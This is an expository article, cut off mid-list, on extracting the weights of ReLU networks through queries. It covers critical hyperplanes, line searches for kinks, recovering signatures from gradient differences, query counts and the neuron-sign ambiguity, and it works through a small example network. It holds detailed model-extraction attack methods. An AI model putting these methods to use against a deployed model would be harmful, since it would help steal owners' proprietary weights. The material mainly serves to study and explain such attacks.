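# Critical hyperplanes in ReLU networks: what switching points reveal about the weights, and why local probing leaves neuron signs open

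## ReLU networks as piecewise-linear functions

A ReLU network is an artificial neural network that alternates weighted sums with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The network computes a piecewise-linear function, meaning that the input space divides into regions and a single linear formula gives the output within each one. The formula changes where a unit switches between zero and nonzero output, and the places where one unit switches make up its critical hyperplane. Someone who can only send inputs to the network and read the outputs can find such places and use them to compute the unit's parameters up to a factor. Measurements around one such place do not show whether that factor is positive or negative, and researchers who try to copy networks through queries have spent much of their effort since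 2020 on determining this sign for each unit.

### Neurons, layers and gradients

Each unit of the network, called a neuron, receives a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ, and adds up the products and a fixed bias b. The result, z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, is the neuron's value before the ReLU, and the neuron outputs ReLU(z). The neuron is active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative.

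A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. The weights of a layer form a matrix W with one row per neuron, and its biases form a vector b. Given an input x, a hidden layer computes Wx + b and then applies the ReLU to each entry. The last layer computes weighted sums without a ReLU. These are the network's raw outputs, which in a classifier are the class scores. The network's parameters are its weights and biases, which are set during training. Its architecture is the number of layers and the number of neurons in each.

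The running example is a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two neurons and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1)

Neuron P has weights (1, 2) and bias −2, and neuron Q has weights (1, −1) and bias 1. The next layer multiplies their outputs by their outgoing weights, which are 2 for P and 3 for Q. At the input (3, 0), P has the value 1 before the ReLU and Q has the value 4, so both are active and the network's output is 2·1 + 3·4 = 14. At (0, 0), P has the value −2, which its ReLU turns into zero, and Q has the value 1, so the output is 3·1 = 3.

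The gradient of a function lists its slope in each input coordinate, which is how fast the output rises when that coordinate increases and the others stay fixed. An affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant, has the same gradient everywhere. For example, the gradient of 5x₁ + x₂ − 1 is (5, 1).

### One affine function in each linear region

Suppose the input moves so little that no neuron changes state. Every ReLU then acts as a multiplication, by 1 if its neuron is active and by 0 if it is inactive. For the first layer as a whole this means ReLU(W₁x + b₁) = D₁(W₁x + b₁), where D₁ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. With one hidden layer, the network becomes

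f(x) = W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂D₁W₁x + (W₂D₁b₁ + b₂).

The product W₂D₁W₁ is a single matrix and the bracketed term is a constant, so f is affine. A second hidden layer turns the product into W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, and each further layer adds another weight matrix and 0-1 matrix on the left. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, write the product as Γ and the collected constants as β, so f(x) = Γx + β. If the network has one output, Γ is a single row whose entries form the gradient of f.

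A linear region is a set of inputs on which no neuron changes state. The 0-1 matrices depend on the input only through the neurons' states, so they stay fixed inside a region and change at its border. The output is continuous across the border because a neuron that is switching has the value zero and contributes nothing under the formula for either neighboring region. The two formulas therefore agree on the border, and only the slope changes.

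In the example, P's switching line is x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 and Q's is x₁ − x₂ = −1. The lines cross at (0, 1) and cut the plane into four wedges.

| P | Q | Sample input | f(x₁, x₂) in the region | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | (−5, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| active | inactive | (0, 3) | 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 | (2, 4) |
| inactive | active | (0, 0) | 3x₁ − 3x₂ + 3 | (3, −3) |
| active | active | (3, 0) | 5x₁ + x₂ − 1 | (5, 1) |

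The last gradient is 2·(1, 2) + 3·(1, −1), which is the product W₂D₁W₁ with both diagonal entries of D₁ equal to one. Changing either entry to zero removes the corresponding neuron's term. Crossing P's line into its active side therefore adds (2, 4) to the gradient, whether or not Q is active. This change is a multiple of P's weights, which makes it possible to recover weights from a kink.

However, two adjacent regions can share the same affine function. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2020) have to assume that this does not happen, but they give an example where it does. If an entire layer is inactive on several neighbouring regions, neurons in earlier layers can switch without affecting the output.

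### Critical hyperplanes and activation boundaries

A critical point, or switching point, is an input at which some neuron's value before the ReLU is zero. The network generally has no gradient there, because its slope differs on the two sides.

For a neuron with weight vector w and bias b, the critical hyperplane is the set of all inputs h to the neuron's layer for which w·h + b = 0. It is a line if the layer has two inputs, a plane if it has three, and in general a flat set with one dimension fewer than the input space. A step along the hyperplane keeps w·h + b at zero, so w is perpendicular to every such step. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Scalar Probes* that the direction of the weights determines the hyperplane's orientation, but its offset from the origin also depends on the bias.

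Someone who queries the network chooses x, the input of the whole network, and controls h only through the layers in between. The activation boundary of a neuron is the set of network inputs x for which h lands on the critical hyperplane. In the first layer h and x are the same thing, and so are the two sets. Further on they come apart. Suppose a third neuron, R, received the outputs of P and Q, with both weights equal to 1 and a bias of −3. Its critical hyperplane would be a straight line in the plane of those two outputs. In the plane of (x₁, x₂) its activation boundary would have three straight pieces:

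- x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, where only P is active;
- 2x₁ + x₂ = 4, where P and Q are both active;
- x₁ − x₂ = 2, where only Q is active.

The boundary bends at (1, 2), where it crosses Q's line, and at (2, 0), where it crosses P's.

Many papers use "hyperplane" for both the activation boundary and the critical hyperplane, and Rolnick and Körding speak of "bent hyperplanes". *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the two separately. The distinction matters in deeper layers, because an attacker measures a piece of the activation boundary, while the neuron's weights describe the critical hyperplane.

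### Changes of parameters that leave the function unchanged

Many parameter settings give the same function. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer together with their outgoing weights, for instance, leaves the function unchanged. In the example, this swaps the two terms of the sum.

Rescaling a neuron also leaves the function unchanged. For every positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by c can be undone by dividing its outgoing weights by c. If P had the weights (10, 20), the bias −20 and the outgoing weight 0.2, f would be the same function. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) notes that reordering works in many kinds of network, while rescaling is more specific to ReLU and other activation functions with this property. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction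 of Neural Network Models*, add two more changes that preserve the function: merging two neurons that have identical weights and biases, and removing a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero.

None of these changes affects the outputs, so no number of queries can detect them. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) conclude that someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot recover the exact parameters of a ReLU network. That person can at best find some member of the class of networks that compute the same function. The size of that class depends on the network. Rolnick and Körding cite a proof by Phuong and Lampert that every architecture has ReLU networks for which reordering and rescaling are the only changes that preserve the outputs. They also show that other ReLU networks allow further such changes, and that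 these networks occur with nonzero probability.

A negative factor generally changes the function the network computes. Taking c = −1 for neuron P replaces its term 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) with −2·ReLU(−x₁ − 2x₂ + 2). The old term minus the new one equals 2·|x₁ + 2x₂ − 2|, so the two networks agree only on P's critical line. At (0, 3), the original gives 8 and the altered network gives 0. The critical line stays the same because, as Abad and colleagues observe, reversing the signs of the weights and the bias together preserves the hyperplane and swaps its active and inactive sides. The hyperplane alone therefore does not determine the neuron's sign.

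The difficulty with signs arises for ReLU but not for the older activation function tanh. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), negating a neuron's incoming weights and bias along with its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, therefore count sign changes among the obvious symmetries of tanh networks. In a ReLU network, the wrong sign gives the wrong function, and an error in one layer also corrupts the inputs that the attacker computes for the next.

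### What an attacker has and wants

The attacker in this literature can make adaptive queries, meaning that it can choose each input after seeing the network's replies to earlier ones. This freedom matters a good deal. In 1993 Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether some two-layer network of three neurons fits a fixed collection of inputs and outputs is NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Their result is for networks of simple threshold units and does not apply to an attacker who picks the inputs.

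Replies can carry more or less information. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, give a common scale of five levels:

1. the most likely class and nothing else;
2. that class with its probability;
3. the top few classes with their probabilities;
4. all classes with their probabilities;
5. the raw outputs.

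Most research has focused on the two ends of the scale. An attacker with raw-output access can estimate slopes by comparing numerical outputs at nearby inputs. An attacker with hard-label access learns only the predicted class, which is a single bit per query if there are two classes, and does not observe slopes.

The usual attacks also assume a lot about the set-up. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any vector of real numbers, and gets replies in 64-bit arithmetic. The second assumption fails for a service that accepts only images with pixel values from 0 to 255. Carlini and colleagues thought many of their assumptions could be relaxed and regarded only the piecewise-linear activation function as fundamental, since a smooth function has no kinks to find. Rolnick and Körding's method does not need the first assumption because it recovers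 the architecture along with the weights, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) is a later attempt to do without it.

The attacker wants a functionally equivalent copy, a network that gives the same output as the original on every input. This is a stricter goal than making a copy that performs the same task about as well, or one that agrees with the original on typical data, even where the original is wrong. Because computers round numbers, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov allow a tolerance. They call two networks (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

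Even with raw outputs, the goal is infeasible in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks with layers of width 3k whose output is nonzero on only a tiny fraction of the inputs. If each input coordinate can take p values, extracting such a network takes on the order of pᵏ queries, because the attacker has to search for those inputs. With 8-bit pixels and k = 10, that is about 2⁸⁰ queries for layers of thirty neurons. Anyone designing an efficient attack therefore has to assume that the target is not such a network. This assumption is reasonable for networks produced by ordinary training, but no theorem backs it.

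Owners have commercial reasons to keep weights secret. Training data and training runs are expensive, and according to Jagielski and colleagues, the search for a good architecture and training settings often costs more than the final run. Secrecy also matters for security and privacy. Someone who has the weights of a spam filter can easily compute messages that it fails to catch. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov add that the weights of a face-recognition model can be enough to reconstruct identifiable pictures of people, and that a language model's weights may reveal credit card numbers from its training text. Many owners therefore only let users query their models, which protects the weights only to the extent that the answers do not determine them.

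### From a uniqueness theorem to cryptanalysis

Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proved that complete knowledge of a tanh network's output determines its architecture, weights and biases, up to the obvious symmetries and under mild conditions on the weights. His proof extends the output function to complex numbers and identifies the layers from its singularities, so it gives no procedure for recovering a network from a finite number of queries. Lowd and Meek studied such queries in 2005, against linear classifiers among others, and in 2016 Tramèr and colleagues used them to train imitations of models that they could only query. Later work on ReLU networks made use of the kinks in their output. Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 how to recover a network with one hidden layer from its gradients, and Jagielski and colleagues made this practical by estimating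 the gradients from outputs at nearby inputs. Rolnick and Körding extended the theory to deeper networks, though their implementation recovered only the first two layers. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov then argued in 2020 that the problem belongs to cryptanalysis. In their analogy, the network is a cipher, its parameters are the secret key, its layers are the cipher's rounds, and an adaptive query is a chosen plaintext, a message that the attacker picks in order to learn about the key. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, whereas designers of neural networks aim at accuracy, so there was little reason to expect networks to be safe. Their attack extracted a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using some three million queries, with a worst-case error of 2⁻²⁵.

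## Finding a switching point and reading a neuron's weights from it

*A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) divides the early attacks on ReLU networks into four steps: find critical points, discard those that belong to later layers, compute each neuron's weights up to sign, and determine the signs. For the first layer, an attacker with access to raw outputs can do the first three steps with finite differences and simple algebra. A network with one hidden layer is enough to show most of the method.

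### Searching along a line

The attacker starts by restricting the network to a random line. It picks a starting point x₀ and a direction v and queries only inputs of the form x₀ + tv, so the output depends on the single number t. This one-variable function is again piecewise linear. A first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b has the value w·x₀ + b + t(w·v) on the line, which rises or falls steadily with t and passes through zero at

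t = −(w·x₀ + b) / (w·v).

Each neuron therefore produces one kink on the line, as Chen, Klivans and Meka note in *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks From Queries*. This fails when the line is parallel to a critical hyperplane or when two neurons are multiples of each other.

On the line x₂ = 0 in the example network, with x₁ = t, the output is 2·ReLU(t − 2) + 3·ReLU(t + 1). Q switches at t = −1 and P at t = 2. The slope is 0 before the first kink, 3 between the two and 5 after the second.

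The attacker does not know any of this, but it can estimate the slope at t with a finite difference, querying two points a small distance ε apart and computing (f(t + ε) − f(t))/ε. If the slopes at the two ends of an interval differ, at least one kink lies between them. The attacker then measures the slope at the midpoint, keeps a half whose ends have different slopes, and repeats. Here the slope is 3 at t = 0 and 5 at t = 10. The slope at 5 is also 5, so there is a kink between 0 and 5. The slope at 2.5 is 5 again, which narrows the interval to 0 to 2.5. Each halving adds one binary digit of precision to the kink's location.

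Jagielski and colleagues found a much faster way to finish the search. If an interval from t₁ to t₂ contains exactly one kink, the function has two straight pieces there, and the attacker already knows a point and a slope on each. Extending the pieces until they meet gives the kink:

t* = t₁ + (y₂ − y₁ − (t₂ − t₁)m₂) / (m₁ − m₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the outputs at the two ends and m₁ and m₂ are the slopes. Between 0 and 10 the pieces are 3t + 3 and 5t − 1. They meet at t = 2, where both equal 9. The attacker queries (2, 0), gets the output 9, and accepts the point. This takes a fixed number of queries and gives the location to more than 20 bits.

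The last query detects intervals with more than one kink. Between t = −5 and t = 10, the left piece is constantly 0 and the right piece is 5t − 1, so they meet at t = 0.2 with a predicted output of 0. But the network returns 3.6, because Q became active at t = −1. After a mismatch, the attacker splits the interval and tries again on each part.

A match does not quite prove that there is only one kink. Several neurons could switch and the true output could still happen to equal the predicted one, in which case the attacker would miss the other kinks. Carlini and colleagues call this case pathological and say it does not occur in practice.

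Equal slopes are a more basic problem. Chen and colleagues give the example

ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ) − ReLU(2x − 2a − δ),

which is zero everywhere except for a small bump between a and a + δ. The slope is zero on both sides of the bump, so comparing the ends of a long interval shows nothing. To find the bump at all, the attacker needs a number of queries on the order of 1/δ.

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) bound the chance of missing a kink in networks with one hidden layer and no biases. On a line with a random Gaussian starting point and direction, a given neuron's kink lies outside the range from −l to l with probability at most 2/(πl). With h neurons and l = h², the chance of missing any of them is at most 2/(πh), or about 0.5% for 128 neurons. They also show that two kinks rarely fall very close together unless the two neurons'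 weight vectors point in nearly the same or opposite directions. Their theorem requires linearly independent weight vectors, so it does not cover hidden layers wider than the input.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues removed this requirement with the first polynomial-time method for arbitrary networks with one hidden layer. The method cuts the line into equal intervals, estimates the gradient at each midpoint, and treats the differences between these gradients as candidate neurons, without isolating individual kinks. It then uses linear regression to fit a combination of the candidates to the network's output. It guarantees a small average squared error on Gaussian inputs, which is weaker than recovering the weights. No bounded number of queries can recover all the weights without an assumption about how far apart the neurons are, since two neurons may be arbitrarily similar.

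### From the change of slope to the weights

Suppose the attacker has found a critical point x* of neuron j. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient in any linear region is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the active neurons, where wᵢ is a neuron's weight vector and aᵢ its outgoing weight. The regions on the two sides of x* have the same active neurons except for j. Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels every term but one:

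(gradient where j is active) − (gradient where j is inactive) = aⱼwⱼ.

Carlini and colleagues show that the same subtraction works for the first layer of a deeper network. If only neuron j switches near x*, the later layers act there as a fixed row of numbers Γ, and the network is f(x) = Γ·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + β, with Γⱼ in place of aⱼ. Both aⱼ and Γⱼ are the neuron's output coefficient, which is the change in the network's output per unit change in the neuron's output within one linear region.

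The attacker does not know this coefficient, but it multiplies every entry of wⱼ. Dividing one entry of the difference by another cancels the coefficient and leaves the ratio of two weights. These ratios determine wⱼ up to a factor. At the critical point, wⱼ·x* + bⱼ = 0, so bⱼ = −wⱼ·x*, which is determined up to the same factor. The weights and bias up to this common factor make up the neuron's signature.

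In the example, the line search found the critical point (2, 0). The gradient is (3, −3) at (1.9, 0) and (5, 1) at (2.1, 0), so the difference is (2, 4). Dividing by the first entry gives the weights (1, 2), and the bias is −(1·2 + 2·0) = −2, which match P's weights and bias. At the other critical point, (−1, 0), the gradients on either side are (0, 0) and (3, −3), which gives the weights (1, −1) and the bias 1 for Q.

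These numbers happen to equal the true parameters because both neurons in the example have a first weight of 1. Rescaling P to the weights (10, 20), for instance, would still give a difference of (2, 4). The attacker also does not know which of the two gradients belongs to the active side, and so cannot tell the sign of the common factor.

The method needs a point where only one neuron switches, and steps short enough that no other neuron does. Carlini and colleagues give a sufficient condition for one hidden layer. If every other neuron's value is more than δ away from zero, a step along a coordinate is safe if it is shorter than δ divided by the sum of the absolute values of the layer's weights. At (2, 0), Q is 3 and the absolute weights of the two neurons add up to 5, so any step below 0.6 is safe. The switching neuron's output coefficient must also be nonzero, or the slope does not change.

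Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that an attack based on critical points extends to other activation functions with sharp bends, such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. With leaky ReLU, the difference of gradients is smaller than with ReLU but has the same direction.

Rolnick and Körding obtain the signature by linear regression instead of comparing gradients. They draw many short line segments around a critical point, find where each segment crosses the boundary, and fit a hyperplane to the crossings. The hyperplane's equation gives the weights and the bias, again up to a factor.

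If a network has several outputs, the attacker can measure a gradient for each one. These gradients form a matrix with one row per output, and when a single neuron switches, each row changes by a multiple of that neuron's weight vector. If P in the example also had an outgoing weight of −1 to a second output, that output's gradient would change by (−1, −2), while the first output's gradient changes by (2, 4). Abad and colleagues combine the measured changes by finding the closest rank-one matrix, meaning one whose rows are all multiples of a single row. This averages out some of the rounding error and needs no further queries, because every reply already contains all the outputs. In their experiments, the estimates improved most clearly in 32-bit arithmetic.

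### Repeated signatures in deeper networks

If the network has more than one hidden layer, a random line also crosses the boundaries of neurons in later layers, and a kink does not show which neuron produced it. The attacker can run the same procedure at every kink and look for results that repeat.

A first-layer neuron gives the same signature at each of its critical points, because the ratios of its weights stay fixed even though its output coefficient may change from region to region. For a second-layer neuron with weight vector u, the difference of gradients is a multiple of uD₁W₁, where D₁ records which first-layer neurons are active. This is a linear combination of the active first-layer neurons' weight vectors, so it changes when a different set of them is active. Carlini and colleagues therefore expect first-layer vectors to appear repeatedly and most vectors from later layers to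 appear once. Because of rounding, they count two measured vectors as a match if enough of their entries agree to within about 10⁻⁵.

In the three-neuron example, critical points on the three straight pieces of neuron R's activation boundary give the weight vectors (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, −1). These vectors don't match, but two critical points on the same piece give matching vectors, so R would pass for a first-layer neuron. The piece x₁ + 2x₂ = 5 also has the same weight ratios as P and differs only in its bias (−5 instead of −2). An accidental match with a first-layer neuron is very unlikely in a wide layer, where R would mix dozens of active neurons, but repeated vectors from one piece are a real concern. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* notes that critical points of a deeper neuron cluster together whenever the layers in between act as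 the same linear map at both points. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) found that such vectors can pass for signatures of the layer under attack, contrary to what researchers had believed, and had to add filters against them.

Rolnick and Körding use a different test for whether a boundary belongs to the first layer. They follow the fitted hyperplane far from the original point and check whether the network still has a kink there. A first-layer boundary is flat everywhere, so it passes. R fails because its boundary contains (1.5, 1), but no neuron switches at (5, −6), which lies on the same line, 2x₁ + x₂ = 4. They also search along segments far from the origin, because boundaries near it are closer together and easier to confuse.

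Matching by repetition needs at least two critical points for every first-layer neuron. Carlini and colleagues treat each critical point found as a random draw from the network's N neurons, as in the coupon collector's problem, and conclude that the attacker needs many more than N log N points. New neurons turn up quickly at first, but once only one is missing, each draw finds it with probability 1/N, so finding it takes N draws on average. With 100 equally likely neurons, seeing each once takes about 519 draws on average, and seeing each twice takes more. The true number can be higher, since neurons are not equally likely to turn up on the lines the attacker searches.

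### Step size and rounding

Curvature causes error in finite differences of a smooth function. A ReLU network has no curvature inside a linear region, so a longer step adds no error until it crosses the next boundary. Past that boundary, the estimate includes another neuron's change of slope, which can be as large as the quantity the attacker wants.

Very short steps fail because of rounding. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, so an output near 1 has an error of roughly 10⁻¹⁶. Dividing by a step of 10⁻⁶ gives a slope error of about 10⁻¹⁰, while dividing by a step of 10⁻¹² gives one of about 10⁻⁴.

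Measuring a full gradient on each side of the boundary involves two lengths, one for stepping away from the critical point and a much shorter one for estimating the slopes, which must not lead back across the boundary. Carlini and colleagues avoid the shorter length by stepping in both directions along each coordinate i. With eᵢ for the unit step in that coordinate, this amounts to computing

[f(x* + εeᵢ) + f(x* − εeᵢ) − 2f(x*)] / ε.

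The contributions of all the other neurons cancel, because steps forward and back change them by equal and opposite amounts. Neuron j contributes on one side only, so the result is its output coefficient times |wⱼᵢ|. At (2, 0), the output is 9. Steps along x₁ give 9 + 5ε and 9 − 3ε, so the formula gives 2. Steps along x₂ give 9 + ε and 9 + 3ε, so it gives 4.

The step can now be orders of magnitude longer, but the formula gives only absolute values, so the attacker no longer knows which of the neuron's weights have the same sign. To find out, the attacker takes one more measurement per weight, stepping along two coordinates at once. For P, stepping along x₁ and x₂ together gives 6 = 2 + 4, so its two weights have the same sign. For Q at (−1, 0), the separate steps each give 3 and the combined step gives 0, so its weights have opposite signs. Together, the measurements take about four queries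 per input coordinate, or roughly 3,100 for one critical point of a network whose inputs are 784-pixel images.

An inexact critical point also causes errors. If neuron j has a small nonzero value s at the supposed critical point, the result contains |wⱼᵢ| − |s|/ε instead of |wⱼᵢ|, as long as the step still crosses the boundary. This is another reason to prefer long steps.

Even rare errors in the gradient estimates can make the copied network much less faithful to the original. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the first weight matrix of their digit-recognition networks to 23 bits on average, but about one gradient estimate in 10,000 was significantly wrong. The attacker computes the bias from all the weights, so one wrong weight also makes the bias wrong, which affects the neuron on every input. To fix this, Jagielski and colleagues trained small corrections to the biases, along with the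 last layer, on the target's outputs. In their worst case, this raised the agreement between a copy with 128 hidden neurons and the original from 80% to 99.75%.

Dividing by the first weight is risky too. If that weight is close to zero, its relative error is large, and the division passes the error on to the other entries. Carlini and colleagues divide by the coordinate with the smallest estimated error. Abad and colleagues instead scale the vector to length 1, which also works when the first weight is exactly zero.

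### Refining a layer

Before any correction, Carlini and colleagues recovered the first layer to about twenty bits of precision, an error of roughly 10⁻⁶. In the second layer the error grew to about 10⁻⁴, which can make recovery of the third layer fail completely, so they refined each layer before moving on to the next.

The refinement uses the rough copy to find better critical points. The attacker computes inputs at which the copied neuron is exactly zero, which needs no queries. The true neuron is only close to zero at these inputs, so the attacker searches a short segment around each one for the true critical point. Each corrected point, expressed as the input h to the neuron's layer, gives an equation w·h + b = 0, and solving these equations together gives new weights. The relative error fell from about 2⁻¹⁵ (3·10⁻⁵) to about 2⁻³⁵ (3·10⁻¹¹) or better. This large improvement makes sense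 because points far apart on a hyperplane fix its orientation better than slopes measured over a tiny step.

The short search sometimes lands on the boundary of a different neuron. Ordinary least squares handles these outliers badly, so Carlini and colleagues use a more robust fitting method. They also make the segments so short that about half of the searches find nothing, because shortening them reduces wrong matches faster than correct ones. If the fit still fails, they keep the old weights.

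### Interfaces that return gradients

Some services explain a prediction by showing which parts of the input mattered most, for instance with a saliency map. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Milli and colleagues showed that such explanations quickly reveal the model. For a linear model, a single gradient is the full list of weights.

For a network with one hidden layer, their method searches a random line for two nearby points with different gradients and subtracts one gradient from the other, without using finite differences. The result is a neuron's weight vector times its outgoing weight, up to sign. Recovering all h neurons takes on the order of h log h queries, however many inputs the network has. If queries return only the network's outputs, the same approach needs about d times as many queries for d inputs, because the attacker has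 to estimate each gradient one coordinate at a time. For 784-pixel images, that means several hundred times as many queries.

This result is theoretical, and Jagielski and colleagues say that nobody had implemented the attack. In their experiments, Milli and colleagues instead trained a copy to match the gradients the target returned. This does not recover the exact weights, but it needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than training a copy on predictions.

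### The results of 2020

Carlini and colleagues tested their complete attack, including the recovery of signs and later layers, on small fully connected networks with one output. A 784-128-1 network has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output. The following figures are from their comparison with the earlier attacks. The output error is an upper bound over all inputs in the tested domain.

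| Network | Parameters | Attack | Queries | Worst-case output error | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2^18.2 | 2^4.5 | 2^−1.7 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^19.2 | 2^−27.4 | 2^−30.2 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2^20.2 | 2^5.1 | 2^−1.8 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^21.5 | 2^−24.7 | 2^−29.4 |
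| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Rolnick and Körding | 2^22 | 2^−3.4 | 2^−12 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^16.0 | 2^−38.0 | 2^−36 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | Rolnick and Körding | 2^25 | failed in ten attempts | failed in ten attempts |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^17.1 | 2^−38.7 | 2^−37 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^17.8 | 2^−23.4 | 2^−27.1 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^18.5 | 2^−40.4 | 2^−39.7 |

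The 100-fold reduction in queries claimed in the paper's abstract applies only to the deeper networks, where the new attack used 64 and about 240 times fewer queries than Rolnick and Körding's. With one hidden layer, it used between two and two and a half times as many queries as the older attack but was more precise. For 784-128-1, the bound on the output error fell from about 34 to about 4·10⁻⁸.

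The output error of 34 is a very different measure from the one Jagielski and colleagues had reported for networks of about the same size, whose copies agreed with the originals on the labels of 99.98% of test images. The table gives the errors for the worst weight and the worst input, so a few failed gradient estimates probably account for most of the gap between the two results, whereas labels can agree despite many small errors.

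## Why measurements around one switching point leave the sign open

A neuron's signature does not show on which side of the hyperplane the neuron is active. More measurements near the same critical point cannot show it either, however precise they are. A ReLU and its mirror image differ only by a linear function. The rest of the network also contributes a linear function near that point, and the attacker sees only the sum, so they cannot tell whether the difference comes from the neuron or from the rest of the network.

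### Two readings of one kink

Let x* be a critical point where a single neuron switches, and let δ be a step short enough that no other neuron changes state. Write w for the neuron's weight vector, c for its output coefficient, and g for the inactive-side gradient, which is the network's gradient next to x* on the side where the neuron is inactive. (For a neuron in a deeper layer, w stands for the gradient of its value before the ReLU with respect to the network's input.) That value is zero at x* and w·δ after the step, so

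f(x* + δ) = f(x*) + g·δ + c·ReLU(w·δ).

For every number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. If z is positive, the first term is z and the second is zero. If z is negative, the first term is zero and subtracting the second leaves z. Replacing ReLU(w·δ) with w·δ + ReLU(−w·δ) gives

f(x* + δ) = f(x*) + (g + c·w)·δ + c·ReLU(−w·δ).

This is the first formula again, with −w in place of w and g + c·w in place of g. The triples (w, c, g) and (−w, c, g + c·w) therefore produce the same output for every short step. They differ in where the neuron is active, and so in which of the two measured gradients belongs to the inactive side. The bias changes sign with the weights, because w·x* + b must remain zero.

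At the critical point (2, 0) of the running example, P has w = (1, 2), c = 2 and g = (3, −3). The other reading is w = (−1, −2), c = 2 and g = (5, 1). Both predict the true outputs for a step of 0.1 along x₁:

| Step | P active on the right (true) | P active on the left (false) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 9 − 0.3 + 0 | 9 − 0.5 + 0.2 | 8.7 |
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| +0.1 | 9 + 0.3 + 0.2 | 9 + 0.5 + 0 | 9.5 |

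A finite difference of any order is a weighted sum of outputs at nearby points, so it is the same under both readings. Choosing queries adaptively does not help either. Since the first reply is the same under both readings, the attacker picks the same second query, gets the same second reply, and so on. Two signs that were equally likely before the queries therefore remain equally likely.

Additional outputs don't reveal the sign. In a network with several outputs, the neuron has a separate coefficient c and a separate g for each output, but the same w for all of them. Reversing w and adjusting every g in the same way reproduces all the outputs.

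### What the curvature reveals

The two-sided difference described earlier cancels g:

f(x* + δ) + f(x* − δ) − 2f(x*) = c·|w·δ|.

The absolute value is never negative, so the result has the same sign as c. In the example it is 9.5 + 8.7 − 18 = 0.2, so c is positive and the kink bends upwards. The attacker learns from this that P raises the output when it is active, but not on which side of the switching point it is active. That side depends on the neuron sign, which is easy to confuse with the sign of c but can't be read from the curvature.

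Stepping along two coordinates at once also gives the relative signs of the entries of w. For P, w must therefore be a positive multiple of either (1, 2) or (−1, −2).

Subtracting the backward output from the forward one gives (2g + c·w)·δ, which is also the same under both readings. Half of 2g + c·w is the average of the two gradients, which is (4, −1) in this example. The attacker therefore learns both gradients and the side on which each applies, but not which gradient includes the neuron's contribution.

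Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extend this analysis from one kink to the whole input space. They measure how the gradient changes across a boundary, along the unit vector perpendicular to it. In a network with one hidden layer, this change equals the neuron's outgoing weight times the length of its weight vector, whichever side is active. For P it is 2√5, or about 4.47. A standard result in polyhedral geometry implies that these numbers, taken for all boundaries, determine a piecewise-linear function up to an added affine function. Even a complete map of the kinks therefore leaves an affine function undetermined, and reversing a neuron in a one-hidden-layer network changes the output only by an affine function.

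### What the proof assumes

In the proof, g can be any vector. An attacker who can rule out either g or g + c·w as the inactive-side gradient can determine the sign.

Suppose the attacker fully knows Q and knows that P is the only other neuron. At (2, 0), Q is active and contributes 3·(1, −1) = (3, −3) to the gradient, so the gradient must be (3, −3) when P is inactive. The attacker measured (3, −3) on the left of the critical point and (5, 1) on the right, so P is active on the right. The attacker can also find P's active side without fully knowing g. As Carlini and colleagues observed, if a step changes one neuron's value and leaves the rest of its layer fixed, the output changes only on that neuron's active side.

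In the example, the attacker does not even need to know Q's sign in advance. With both signatures and both output coefficients, it can compute the gradient that each combination of signs predicts at (0, 0):

- both signs as in the original: (3, −3);
- P reversed: (1, −7);
- Q reversed: (0, 0);
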